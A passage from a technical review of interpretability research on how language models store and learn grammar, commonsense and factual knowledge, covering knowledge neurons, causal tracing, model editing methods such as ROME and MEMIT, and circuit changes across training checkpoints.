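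Two neurons stood out, in layers 9 and 10 of 12 (counting from zero). One appeared for every combination with "these" or "those" and never for "this" or "that". The other appeared for most combinations with "this" or "that" and never for the plural words. Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words not used in the search, such as "two", "both" and "several", and raised the probability of most singular ones. The neuron therefore affects grammatical number beyond the four words used to find it.

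The effect also extended to words that are not grammatically plural, such as "scattered", which became less probable even though "scattered rioting" is grammatical. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together and only approximates the rule. The neuron could instead represent plural meaning, which "scattered" usually has.

To compare grammar with facts, they measured how similar the neurons' scores were across prompts. If $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of a matrix containing the scores for $n$ prompts, each scaled to length one, the measure is

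$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

This measure is 1 if every prompt gives the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. In BERT, the agreement tests scored 0.55 to 0.67, within the range for factual relations (0.21 to 0.87). In GPT-2, the agreement tests scored only 0.15 to 0.24, while the lowest score for a factual relation was about 0.27. The claim that grammar is as localized as facts is well supported for BERT but not for GPT-2. In LLaMA-2, suppressing the neurons had a smaller effect, which Niu and colleagues attribute to each neuron mattering less in a larger model.

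In BERT, the neurons for both grammar and facts were mostly in the top layers. Niu and colleagues say this refutes the view that syntax is found in lower layers than meaning. But they used attribution, which shows which neurons affect the final choice of word, while Tenney and colleagues used probes, which show where information becomes available. BERT could detect in an early layer that a noun is plural and use this to choose "those" in a late one.

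BERT preferred the grammatical word in 97 to 100 per cent of cases before the intervention, and switching off the relevant neurons reversed at most 5.2 per cent of its choices. The same technique had also been unreliable for facts, with success rates between 1.7 and 47.9 per cent in earlier tests on other models. The evidence for causal localization is good, but the shifts in probability are usually too small to change what the model writes. This may be because other neurons carry the same information, as they often do for facts.

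Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer in order to edit a fact. It was far more successful on the edited prompt itself, at 96 to 100 per cent in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2, but much less so on prompts that should have changed as a result:

- After they changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".
- After they changed the person who treats a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".
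- After they changed "The authors near the taxi drivers are" to end in "is", the model still used the plural for "The pilots near the taxi drivers".

They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. How far this follows depends on how knowledge is defined. Models often learn even ordinary facts in only one direction (the reversal curse), so the failure with Rome doesn't mean that the MLP layer stores nothing about capitals. The third example is also partly a product of the method, because ROME attaches the new answer to one subject and so was unlikely to change a rule that applies to all plural nouns. The examples are better evidence that ROME edits narrow associations than that models lack broader knowledge.

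### When grammar appears in training

Models seem to learn grammar gradually, starting with frequent patterns. The checkpoint studies reviewed in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* found that models learn common words and short sequences first, and rarer constructions and agreement between distant words later. A model may therefore get "the keys are" right long before "the keys to the old wooden cabinet are". Some studies also found short periods in which the model's internal handling of syntax changes rapidly.

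For comparison, *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) followed features for nine academic subjects through 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. Fewer than 3 per cent of the features were active in the first 1,000 steps. That share rose most between steps 30,000 and 40,000, by 56 percentage points, and almost all were active by step 143,000. Features for physics and mathematics appeared earlier than those for history and biology.

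Together, these results suggest that models learn simple grammar before most subject knowledge, but the two were measured differently. A feature that responds to questions about chemistry shows that the model can recognise the topic, but not that it has learned any chemistry. Sawmya and colleagues also trained their sparse autoencoder only on the final checkpoint, so it could have missed a topic that the model represented differently at step 5,000. Rare constructions take a long time to learn, so a model probably learns some common facts before it masters all of its grammar.

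### Why common sense is harder to trace

Causal tracing measures the probability of one correct answer, but a prompt such as "People eat" has many correct answers. In this invented example, a researcher corrupts the prompt and then restores one layer's activation.

| Run | P("rice") | P("bread") | P("meat") | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Corrupted | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
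| Restored | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The layer repairs only a ninth of the damage when measured by "rice", but more than all of it when measured by "bread". Summing over all acceptable answers gives the sensible result, that the layer restores the knowledge that people eat food, but this requires a complete list of those answers. Scoring an edit has the same problem, since a model that outputs "bread" instead of "rice" has not made a mistake. Researchers have avoided this by having the model judge whole statements or by having another model grade its answers.

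### Plausibility judgments in GPT-2

In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL whether statements from the PEP3k and 20Q data sets, such as "Soil absorbs oil", are true or false.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL judged about 51 to 52 per cent of statements correctly, roughly chance, and causal tracing found no clear pattern. After fine-tuning on the task, it judged 77 per cent of PEP3k statements and 74 per cent of 20Q statements correctly, and tracing found a clear pattern. Gupta and colleagues conclude that tracing needs a model that performs well. This is reasonable, because restoring an activation cannot bring back an answer that the model never had. But the results don't show whether fine-tuning revealed knowledge from pre-training or created a new mechanism for judging statements.

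Facts depend mainly on the subject, whereas the plausibility of a statement like "Soil absorbs oil" depends on the subject, verb and object. Gupta and colleagues therefore corrupted each in turn. In GPT-2 XL on PEP3k, the effect was largest at layer 5 for the subject and the verb and at layer 12 for the object. These layers are earlier than the middle layers where facts are usually found.

They then corrected wrong judgments with an adapted version of MEMIT, a method that edits several MLP layers at once. Plain MEMIT edits the subject token in a five-layer window ending at the layer with the largest effect. The adapted version can edit the last token of the subject, verb or object, and also considers windows of three or five layers with the highest average effect. For the object in GPT-2 XL, plain MEMIT's rule would select layers 8 to 12, while the highest five-layer average was at layers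 9 to 13. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy.

| Data set | Model | Plain MEMIT | Adapted MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3k | GPT-2 Large | 88.5 | 93.8 |
| PEP3k | GPT-2 XL | 90.5 | 95.1 |
| 20Q | GPT-2 Large | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| 20Q | GPT-2 XL | 90.3 | 92.3 |

Some of the gain could come from trying more settings on the statements used for scoring. On new PEP3k statements, though, editing the verb in GPT-2 XL still scored 91.9, compared with 84.7 for editing the subject and 80.9 for further fine-tuning. On 20Q, editing the subject scored highest on the statements used for tuning, but editing the object scored highest on new ones.

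The edits did poorly by the standard of editable localization, because they changed many judgments that should have stayed the same and had little effect on related ones that should have changed. Gupta and colleagues tested each edit on related statements. For "Soil absorbs oil", these included a paraphrase ("Dirt soaks up oil"), a reason ("Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil") and a different claim whose judgment should not change ("Rocks absorb oil"). Editing the verb on PEP3k corrected 88 per cent of the mistakes, but the share of paraphrases judged correctly rose only from 34 to 37 per cent, and the share of reasons judged correctly stayed at 31 per cent. Of the judgments that should have stayed the same, 42 per cent changed. Edits on 20Q did less damage.

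### Common sense in free text

*Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs* (2024) used longer answers. For a prompt about what someone who is about to get married wants, the target answer is "live happily ever after". The data set has 15,600 items covering 23 relations, with target answers averaging 16 tokens. To trace such an answer, the researchers corrupted the part of the prompt before the relation and restored one layer at a time. Instead of using the usual probability, they averaged ratings from GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 8B of how similar the output was to the target. They also repeated the test with different personal names, to separate general knowledge from associations with a particular name.

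Across 2,300 items, the important MLP layers were mostly in the early and middle parts of the model, while the important attention layers were scattered through most of it. The paper concludes that commonsense knowledge is more dispersed than factual knowledge, which it places in early and middle MLP layers.

The length of the answers may partly explain the difference. A 16-token sentence involves choices about grammar and wording as well as common sense, and restoring any layer that helps with these could raise the rating. The paper's second test, which compares each layer's input and output, adds little support for its conclusion because the paper interprets a similarity near zero as a large contribution in one place and a small one in another.

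The paper's editing results also point towards MLP layers. For each item, its method separately chooses which MLP layers and which attention layers to edit. In GPT-J, 60.3 per cent of edits succeeded, compared with 58.5 per cent without the attention edits and only 18.8 per cent without the MLP edits. Attention layers may help the model produce commonsense answers, but changing them contributed little to these edits. Choosing layers separately for each item helped more, raising the score on a further test of common sense from 31.5 to 41.7.

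Reddy and Kuo (2025), in *CaseEdit*, tested edits about household objects, for example that a particular butter knife is for tightening screws. They did not try to locate the knowledge. After 50 edits with AlphaEdit, a method that limits changes to other knowledge, the model gave the intended answer 93 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for plain MEMIT. Gupta and colleagues' version of MEMIT reached 87 per cent, but it was tested on the older GPT-2 XL instead of a Llama model, so the comparison is unfair to it.

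These edits worked well partly because they resemble edits to facts. Each question had five options and one correct answer, so a method designed for (France, capital, Paris) could treat (butter knife, use, tightening screws) the same way. However, the edited model was not very confident in the new answers. A single AlphaEdit edit raised the average probability of the new answer from 14 to 37 per cent, and after 100 edits it had fallen to 29 per cent.

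### Comparing the three kinds of knowledge

Researchers have applied causal tracing to all three kinds of knowledge in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. This makes it the best available comparison.

| Knowledge | What the model had to do | Where MLP layers had the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Complete a statement | Middle layers, at the end of the subject |
| Common sense | Judge a statement true or false, after fine-tuning | Layer 5 for subject and verb, layer 12 for object |
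| Subject–verb agreement | Choose the form of the verb | Layers 30 to 35 |

For agreement, Niu and colleagues found that attention peaked before the MLP layers, at about layer 25. For facts, the MLP layers usually act first. Niu and colleagues also found factual prompts that did not follow that order, so the contrast is a matter of degree.

The three tasks in the table differ in more than the kind of knowledge, so the table does not establish that common sense sits at the bottom of a model, facts in the middle and grammar at the top. Only the commonsense model had been fine-tuned for its task, and only that model answered with a true-or-false label. Elhelo and colleagues found that the components behind a single fact differ depending on whether the model answers a true-or-false question or completes a sentence. The gap between facts and common sense in the table could therefore exist even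 if a model stored both in the same way.

The evidence for language-specific neurons at both ends of the network depends less on the prompt, since Tang and colleagues measured activity on ordinary Wikipedia text in several model families. Their location also makes sense, because a model has to convert words from a particular language at the start and produce them again at the end. But the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B are also in the first few layers, so early layers are not reserved for language.

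Neurons also differ in how widely they apply, regardless of layer. The plural neuron in BERT affected many words and sentences, while a knowledge neuron for France's capital is useful only for a few prompts. This is because agreement is a general rule, while each capital has to be learned separately. Commonsense knowledge probably lies between the two. The fact that soil absorbs oil is a specific association, but it also follows from soil being porous. The failed reasoning tests suggest that editing the association does not change the more general knowledge.

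A fairer comparison would use one model and one format. For example, researchers could ask the model whether "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", "Soil absorbs oil" and "The authors are here" are acceptable statements, and corrupt the same part of each. Wang, Li and colleagues come closer to this when they compare OLMo-7B with a mixture-of-experts model, because they use the same method to score components on linguistic, commonsense and factual relations.

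## How pre-training lays down facts

A model starts pre-training with random weights and knows no facts. By the end, it can name the capitals of most countries. To study how models learn facts, some researchers train small models on invented facts, which lets them control how often the model sees each fact. Others examine public checkpoints of larger models trained on ordinary text.

### General statistics first, individual facts later

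Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, adapted from those of Allen-Zhu and Li. For each person, the researchers held some sentence templates out of training for testing, so the model could not score well by repeating a memorised sentence.

To tell when the model knew something about a person, they calculated the best possible score without such knowledge. Take a person's university, which is worth about 8.2 bits if there are 300 equally common options. A model that has learned the list, but not who went where, is missing all 8.2 bits, and this is its average error, or loss. A model can beat this baseline only by knowing something about individual people. Training went through three phases:

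1. The model quickly learned how common each answer was, and its loss fell to the baseline.
2. The loss stayed at the baseline, and accuracy stayed close to zero. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.
3. The loss fell again as the model learned which attributes belonged to which person.

The pattern held across learning rates and model sizes. In the third phase, as the model gained knowledge of people in its training data, it also began to hallucinate, giving confident wrong answers about people who were not in the data.

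### What the model learns during the plateau

Zucchet and colleagues suspected that during the plateau the model learns which positions to attend to. Training corrects a model by sending the prediction error back along the connections that produced the prediction. If the position that predicts the university attends only weakly to the person's name, little of the error reaches the MLP layers that process the name, so they learn slowly.

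They tested this with an attention-patching experiment:

1. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints along the way.
2. They started a second model from scratch, but replaced its attention patterns with those of one reference checkpoint throughout training. Attention patterns set how much each position reads from each earlier one.
3. They repeated this with other checkpoints and compared how fast the second model learned.

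The second model's MLP layers began with random weights, so it had to learn the facts itself. It learned faster with attention patterns from later checkpoints, and most of the improvement came from checkpoints within the plateau. The second model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the plateau. This is good causal evidence that attention limits how fast this model can learn facts.

Attention patterns from the reference model at steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. The reference model then attended mainly to the words that state the attribute, such as "holds a degree in", which are enough to learn what answers are common. Attention to the name rose throughout the plateau. An earlier stage, in which the first layer gathers the pieces of a name at its last token, took only a few hundred training steps.

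The plateau may also have a statistical cause, since a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. Both explanations fit the finding that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The model could learn to use names from a few frequent people, but it then learned facts about the rare ones more slowly. To shorten the plateau without this slowdown, Zucchet and colleagues trained the model on a small group first and on everyone afterwards, which increased the total amount it learned. Ordinary text mentions some subjects far more often than others, so a plateau in a large model could be short and hard to notice.

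### Small gains and partial forgetting

In ordinary pre-training, a fact may appear once and then not again for billions of words. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured what happens in between. They resumed training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted 120 passages about invented entities, such as a government of Mars. Each passage appeared once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between appearances.

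After each exposure, the probability of the right words jumped within a few steps and then declined. If the next exposure came before the gain had disappeared, the gains added up. Chang and colleagues measured the share of the gain that remained after $t$ steps:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of the right words, measured before the first exposure, at the peak after the last one, and $t$ steps after that peak. The share of the gain that the model kept fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of $t$. For example, a model that kept 80 per cent of the gain after 10 steps and 60 per cent after 100 would keep about 40 per cent after 1,000.

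Repeating a passage word for word produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had reached similar levels. This may be one reason why removing duplicates from training data helps. The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. Later checkpoints therefore seem to contain more knowledge because they have been trained on more facts, more often.

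If a fact appears so rarely in training that a model forgets each gain before the next exposure, the model may never learn it, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending the forgetting curves beyond the measured range, so its exact value is uncertain, but it could explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. The threshold also depends on the training settings, as models forgot faster when the researchers cut the batch, the number of text sequences per training step, from 2,048 to 128.

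Common patterns should therefore appear before rare ones, and several checkpoint studies suggest that they do. Okada and colleagues found that in Pythia-70M, a simple code completion became the top prediction at step 1,000, an idiom at step 2,000, a grammatical completion at step 3,000, and "Washington" only at step 32,000. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) compared models trained on web text from different years. Test items whose likelihood varied more between those models improved more in later training. The greater variation suggests that the web covered these items less consistently.

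The mix of training data can also change which of three learning phases appear and when, as *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found in controlled experiments on comparing two entities. OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text, went through the same phases. Comparing entities takes more than recall, but the result suggests that phased learning is not limited to tiny models.

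### Recognising a fact before recalling it

A model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France before it can name the capital. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models only on plain statements of each fact, then asked them either for the answer or whether a proposed answer was right.

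All eight models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. This gap was not visible in the training loss, which could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed. Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models, still had a gap at the end. Continued training on unrelated facts harmed recall more than recognition, a kind of damage covered in the next section.

This fits with what Elhelo and colleagues suggest, that choosing an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. The gap could therefore reflect a single stored fact that becomes stronger with training.

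Davidson and colleagues taught the facts by fine-tuning finished models, so they did not observe the gap in pre-training. As an indirect check, they asked commercial models about past share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which differ in how much people write about them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted the correct score in 80 per cent of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88 per cent. Across topics and years, the models could neither recall nor recognise the answer where coverage was thin, could only recognise it where coverage was moderate, and could do both where coverage was dense. The amount written about a topic is only a rough guide to what a company used for training, but the order, with recognition before recall, matches the controlled experiment.

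### Attention heads and MLP layers in OLMo-7B

Hakimi and colleagues followed 160 facts through OLMo-7B's training. They tested checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 200,000, plus the final model. By step 25,000, the model gave the right first token for 80 per cent of facts about places, but it did not reach that rate for people's names until step 70,000. By about step 65,000, the right name was usually among the model's ten most likely answers, but the model still had to learn to rank it first. The researchers attribute the slower learning of names to the training text, which contains many more prominent people than prominent places.

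Step 25,000 is about 105 billion tokens into training, before the first checkpoint Chang and colleagues used. This may be why they found no improvement in learning speed between their checkpoints. If the attention patterns for recalling facts had already formed by then, all three checkpoints came after any plateau.

Hakimi and colleagues used information flow routes to see which attention heads and MLP layers contributed to each token, then assigned each component the broadest role it qualified for. General components contribute to tokens throughout a sentence, and entity components contribute mainly to the subject and the answer. Relation components contribute to answers for one relation, such as capitals, and fact-specific components contribute only to the answers for particular facts.

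| Attention heads, out of 1,024 | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Relation | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-specific | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 (11%) | 423 (41%) |

General heads appeared first, and most of them kept their role. Fact-specific heads changed the most, often becoming inactive again. The fact-specific heads in the final model and those in the checkpoint just before it had an overlap of only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two sets of 99 heads, that would mean about 33 in common.

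That comparison covers a long stretch of training, from the last checkpoint at step 200,000 to the end of training after step 651,000. A head can also gain or lose the role easily, because Hakimi and colleagues' definition lets it qualify by contributing to a single answer token of a single fact, as long as it has no broader role. Some of the turnover could therefore come from small changes in a few predictions.

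MLP layers changed less than attention heads. All 32 contributed to the answers, and most had a general role throughout. Many switched to a relation role around steps 35,000 to 40,000, when accuracy passed 80 per cent, but those that specialised usually became general again. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that MLP layers provide a stable base while attention adapts. They caution that their high cut-off for MLP layers may exaggerate this stability, and that a whole layer is more likely to look general than a single head because it contains thousands of neurons.

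### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Wang and colleagues looked at individual neurons and found a much less stable picture in OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B is a dense model, meaning that it runs all its MLP neurons on every token, while OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model in their comparison, runs 8 of the 64 experts in each layer. At each checkpoint, they used their log-probability score to rank the neurons on 906 examples of linguistic, commonsense, factual and social associations. They then compared the top 1 per cent with the top 1 per cent at the next checkpoint:

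$$J = \frac{\text{neurons in both lists}}{\text{neurons in either list}}$$

If two lists of 100 neurons have 9 in common, the overlap is 9/191, or about 5 per cent. If they have 61 in common, the overlap is 61/139, or about 44 per cent. These are close to the values for OLMo-7B and OLMoE at the end of training.

| Measure | OLMo-7B (dense) | OLMoE (mixture of experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of top MLP neurons, end of training | 4.9% | 44.2% |
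| Same, average over steps 100,000 to 600,000 | 6.1% | 25.3% |
| Overlap of top attention units, end of training | 15.1% | 57.7% |
| Recall lost without the top attention head | 16.5% | 0.1% |
| Recall lost without the top ten heads | 50.4% | 9.4% |
| Recall lost without the top 1% of MLP neurons | 96.2% | 35.5% |

OLMoE's MLP overlap reached 27 per cent at step 70,000, fell to 17 per cent at step 200,000 and then rose for the rest of training. In OLMo-7B, the overlap peaked at 10 per cent and then declined. Its final value is still about ten times what two random lists would give, so some of the important neurons persist.

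The last three rows come from ablation tests that measured how often the right answer was among the model's top ten. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts design spreads knowledge over more components, while the dense model depends on a few fragile ones. The size of the difference is impressive, but the two models also differ in other ways:

- OLMoE's training data contained more code and mathematics.
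- OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMoE has 16.
- OLMoE trained for 1.2 million steps and OLMo-7B for 600,000.

Training length cannot explain the whole gap in stability, because OLMoE's overlap was already about four times as high over the same range of steps. Differences in data and depth are harder to rule out as causes without training a matched pair of models.

The ablations are also not quite equivalent. Ten heads are 1 per cent of OLMo-7B's heads but 4 per cent of OLMoE's, which makes OLMoE's resilience more striking. The MLP ablation, however, may overstate OLMoE's resilience. OLMoE uses only an eighth of its experts on any token, so many of the ablated neurons may have been idle on a given prompt. The test also measured only recall of these associations, so OLMo-7B's 96 per cent loss could mean that it had lost the facts or that it could no longer predict text properly.

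Some other mixture-of-experts models behave differently from OLMoE. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) switched off the ten experts that each model used most for questions about capitals. On a scale where 1 means the right answer always ranks first, the score fell from 1.0 to 0.93 in Mixtral, from 1.0 to 0.76 in OLMoE and from 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen 1.5-MoE.

Bandarkar and colleagues contrast the claim that storage is distributed with growing evidence that experts specialise. Their own tests on factual questions support specialisation. Both can be true if particular facts depend on particular experts but no small group of components supports most facts.

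### Steady layers and changing neurons

Hakimi and colleagues found steady MLP layers in OLMo-7B, but Wang and colleagues found rapidly changing MLP neurons in the same model family. A hypothetical layer with four neurons shows how both findings can be right.

| | Contribution at one checkpoint | Contribution at the next |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 5 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 4 | 2 |
| Neuron C | 2 | 4 |
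| Neuron D | 1 | 5 |
| Whole layer | 12 | 12 |

The top half of the neurons changes from A and B to C and D, so the overlap is zero, but the layer's total contribution stays the same. Researchers would therefore find a complete turnover if they tracked the top neurons but no change if they tracked whole layers.

The two studies also measured different things. Hakimi and colleagues recorded whether an MLP layer contributed to most tokens. Wang and colleagues measured how much a component raised the probability of the right answer, and by that measure even whole layers of OLMo-7B were not very stable. The importance of its MLP layers at one checkpoint had an average correlation of only 0.54 with their importance at another, compared with 0.97 in OLMoE. A layer can contribute to most tokens while its importance for particular answers changes during training.

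Wang and colleagues also found that OLMo-7B's top MLP neurons changed more than its top attention units, the opposite of what the layer-level comparison suggests. Hakimi and colleagues compared 1,024 heads with 32 whole MLP layers, so their result does not show that attention units are less stable than MLP units of similar size.

### Whether facts move or the scores are unstable

When the neurons ranked most important change between checkpoints, the knowledge may have moved to other weights, or the ranking may have changed while the knowledge stayed where it was. If thousands of neurons have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in the weights can push many of them above or below the cut-off for the top 1 per cent.

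Attribution results can vary a lot even when the model's weights do not change. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) ranked neurons for each of several answers in which a model got stuck repeating itself. For answers to the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10 per cent in one model and 21 per cent in another. Because the weights were identical, these differences cannot be evidence that anything stored in the model had moved.

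Methods for finding circuits have a similar problem, because the circuit they find can change with the prompts used. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), the importance of a component in GPT-2 small varies between prompts even when measured with exact causal methods, and small fluctuations produce different circuits when only the top components are kept. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps, finds quite different circuits when researchers draw a new sample of similar prompts. A less noisy method gave circuits that were at least as consistent, and usually more so, and that reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

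This evidence applies only partly to OLMo-7B, because Wang and colleagues used one set of examples for all checkpoints. Scoring OLMoE the same way gave a fairly stable set of neurons, so the method does not produce turnover in every model. But OLMoE's importance gains were more concentrated, with an average of 49 per cent going to the top 1 per cent of neurons, compared with 26 per cent in OLMo-7B. A wider gap between the top neurons and the rest would make a ranking more stable even if the two models' scores were equally noisy.

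The components that carry out a computation may also change during training while its steps stay the same. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found this in the circuit that completes sentences such as "John gave a drink to", where individual components changed, sometimes late in training. One attention head seems able to take over the function of another. It is less clear whether other neurons can take over from MLP neurons that store a particular fact, since they would have to learn the fact too.

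A more direct test would take the neurons that ranked highest at step 500,000 and switch them off at step 600,000. If recall survived, the model would have come to rely on other neurons. If recall collapsed, the old neurons would still matter, and much of the turnover would come from the ranking. Until someone runs such a test, the low overlap in OLMo-7B is better evidence that a list of top neurons goes out of date quickly than that facts keep moving between weights.

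### Knowledge circuits in continual pre-training

Continual pre-training makes it easier to watch a model learn a set of facts the researchers have chosen. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained four existing models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on invented biographies. At each checkpoint they used EAP-IG to find a knowledge circuit, a set of connections that kept at least 70 per cent of the model's performance on the new facts. The circuits performed better on facts that extended something the model already knew than on completely new ones, and better on frequent facts than on rare ones.

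To see whether a few connections came to dominate, they calculated the entropy of each circuit's importance scores, the measure Tang and colleagues used to find language-specific neurons. Entropy is lower when importance is concentrated in fewer connections. Four equally important connections give an entropy of 1.39, while one with 70 per cent of the importance and three with 10 per cent each give 0.94. In all four models, entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown came after seven passes through the data in GPT-2 Small, four in GPT-2 Medium and one in the two larger models.

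Ou and colleagues interpret this as a shift from forming a circuit to optimising it. They tested this in GPT-2 Small by taking a circuit's connections from one checkpoint and using them at all the others. All of these fixed circuits improved, but only after the formation phase. Those with connections from after the shift ended up performing 54 per cent better on average than those with connections from before it. Since the connections were fixed, the later gains must have come from changes in what the components computed.

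As the circuit formed, attention heads that carry information about the subject to the final position emerged in the middle and deeper layers, where there had been almost none before. Ou and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers first learn to extract facts, and the lower layers then enrich the subject's representation. They have direct evidence for the first step, but they infer the second because performance kept improving after the circuit's structure had settled. They did not measure what the lower layers had stored.

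The order is similar to that in Zucchet and colleagues' small model, where attention patterns formed before the model learned the facts. However, GPT-2 could already recall facts before this training, so it is surprising that it had to form new extraction heads. During part of the formation phase, it may have been adjusting to an unfamiliar kind of text. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their model on biographies of new people in the format it already knew, its attention patterns hardly changed.

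Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, extended the approach from single facts to concepts. They took everyday knowledge, such as the fact that dogs can run and have four legs, and gave each concept an invented name. They trained four models, with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, first on these concepts and then on unrelated biographies. The main results come from the smallest model, GPT-2 Large.

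As the model learned a concept, the circuit for that concept became denser, with more connections between its components, and then stabilised. During the later training, density rose briefly and then declined. The model tended to learn concepts with denser circuits better, but also to forget them more, with rank correlations of about 0.45 for both. Randomly constructed circuits showed almost no such correlation.

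The link between strong learning and strong forgetting is partly built into the measures. If $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the model's scores for the right answer before learning, after learning and after the later training, then

$$\text{learning} = s_1 - s_0, \qquad \text{forgetting} = s_1 - s_2$$

Both contain $s_1$, so a concept with a high score after the first stage will tend to have high values for both, even if its circuit is no more fragile than others.

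Similar concepts also interfered with each other. When GPT-2 Large learned a concept alongside its 100 most similar ones, it gave the right answers an average probability of 57.5 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent alongside the 100 least similar. The other three models showed the same pattern, and it persisted when the concepts shared no words. This may be because circuits for similar concepts overlapped more. Ou and colleagues found that existing knowledge helped, but they added facts about subjects the model already knew, while here the models had to distinguish between similar new concepts.

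Training order also mattered. Learning what things are like and what they are used for made categories much easier to learn afterwards, but the reverse order helped far less.

Yao and colleagues then used circuits to choose which earlier examples to repeat during new training. They trained GPT-2 Large on recent real-world facts, then on biographies mixed with some of the earlier examples. The table shows the model's accuracy on the real-world facts after the second round of training.

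| Share replayed | Random choice | Densest circuits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 11.8% | 22.5% |
| 5% | 40.4% | 51.6% |
| 10% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Choosing examples by circuit density also worked better than choosing them by gradient size. A noisy circuit method can therefore still help identify which facts are at risk, at least in this one small model. The amount of replay mattered more than the choice of examples, since random replay at 10 per cent preserved more than circuit-based replay at 5 per cent.

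## What happens when fine-tuning adds new facts

A pre-trained model can still learn new facts, such as that a politician has changed parties. A little fine-tuning is usually enough for the model to repeat the fact correctly, but it may still fail on questions that depend on the fact, such as who leads the politician's new party.

### Reciting a fact and answering a question about it

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model that has memorised a text can answer questions about it. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with the same six attributes as in their later work on storage capacity. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on the other half. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model a question format but no facts about the people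 in the test.

| Biographies of each person in pre-training | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, with sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One, with its sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |
| One, with questions about half of the people mixed in | 86.6% |

The model in the first row could complete the biographies almost perfectly, and it learned the answers in the fine-tuning data, but it could rarely answer questions about people who were not in that data. It did best on birth dates, at 33 per cent, which always came straight after the person's name in the biographies. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

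To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a nearly linear probe to predict a person's remaining attributes from the model's activations at several points in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2 per cent of the time at earlier points and almost 100 per cent of the time at the word just before the employer. The model seems to have linked the employer to the preceding details, such as the birth date and university, instead of to the name, so a question that gives only the name leaves out the details needed to retrieve the employer. In the model trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probe could predict all six attributes almost perfectly straight after the name.

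Training on varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people with only one biography. The model therefore seems to learn a general way of storing facts, which it can apply to people it has read little about.

### Covering the ways a relation is phrased

In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) studied the same problem mathematically, using a simplified model with one attention layer and one MLP layer. Each pre-training example contains a subject, a phrase for the relation and an answer, as in "Anya hails from Princeton". The fine-tuning questions contain only the subject and a marker for the question format.

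Xu and Chen prove that the MLP layer learns features for the relation phrases during pre-training, and that fine-tuning can link the question marker to these features. The model can then answer questions about subjects it saw only in pre-training. This works only if the fine-tuning facts cover enough of the relation phrases from pre-training.

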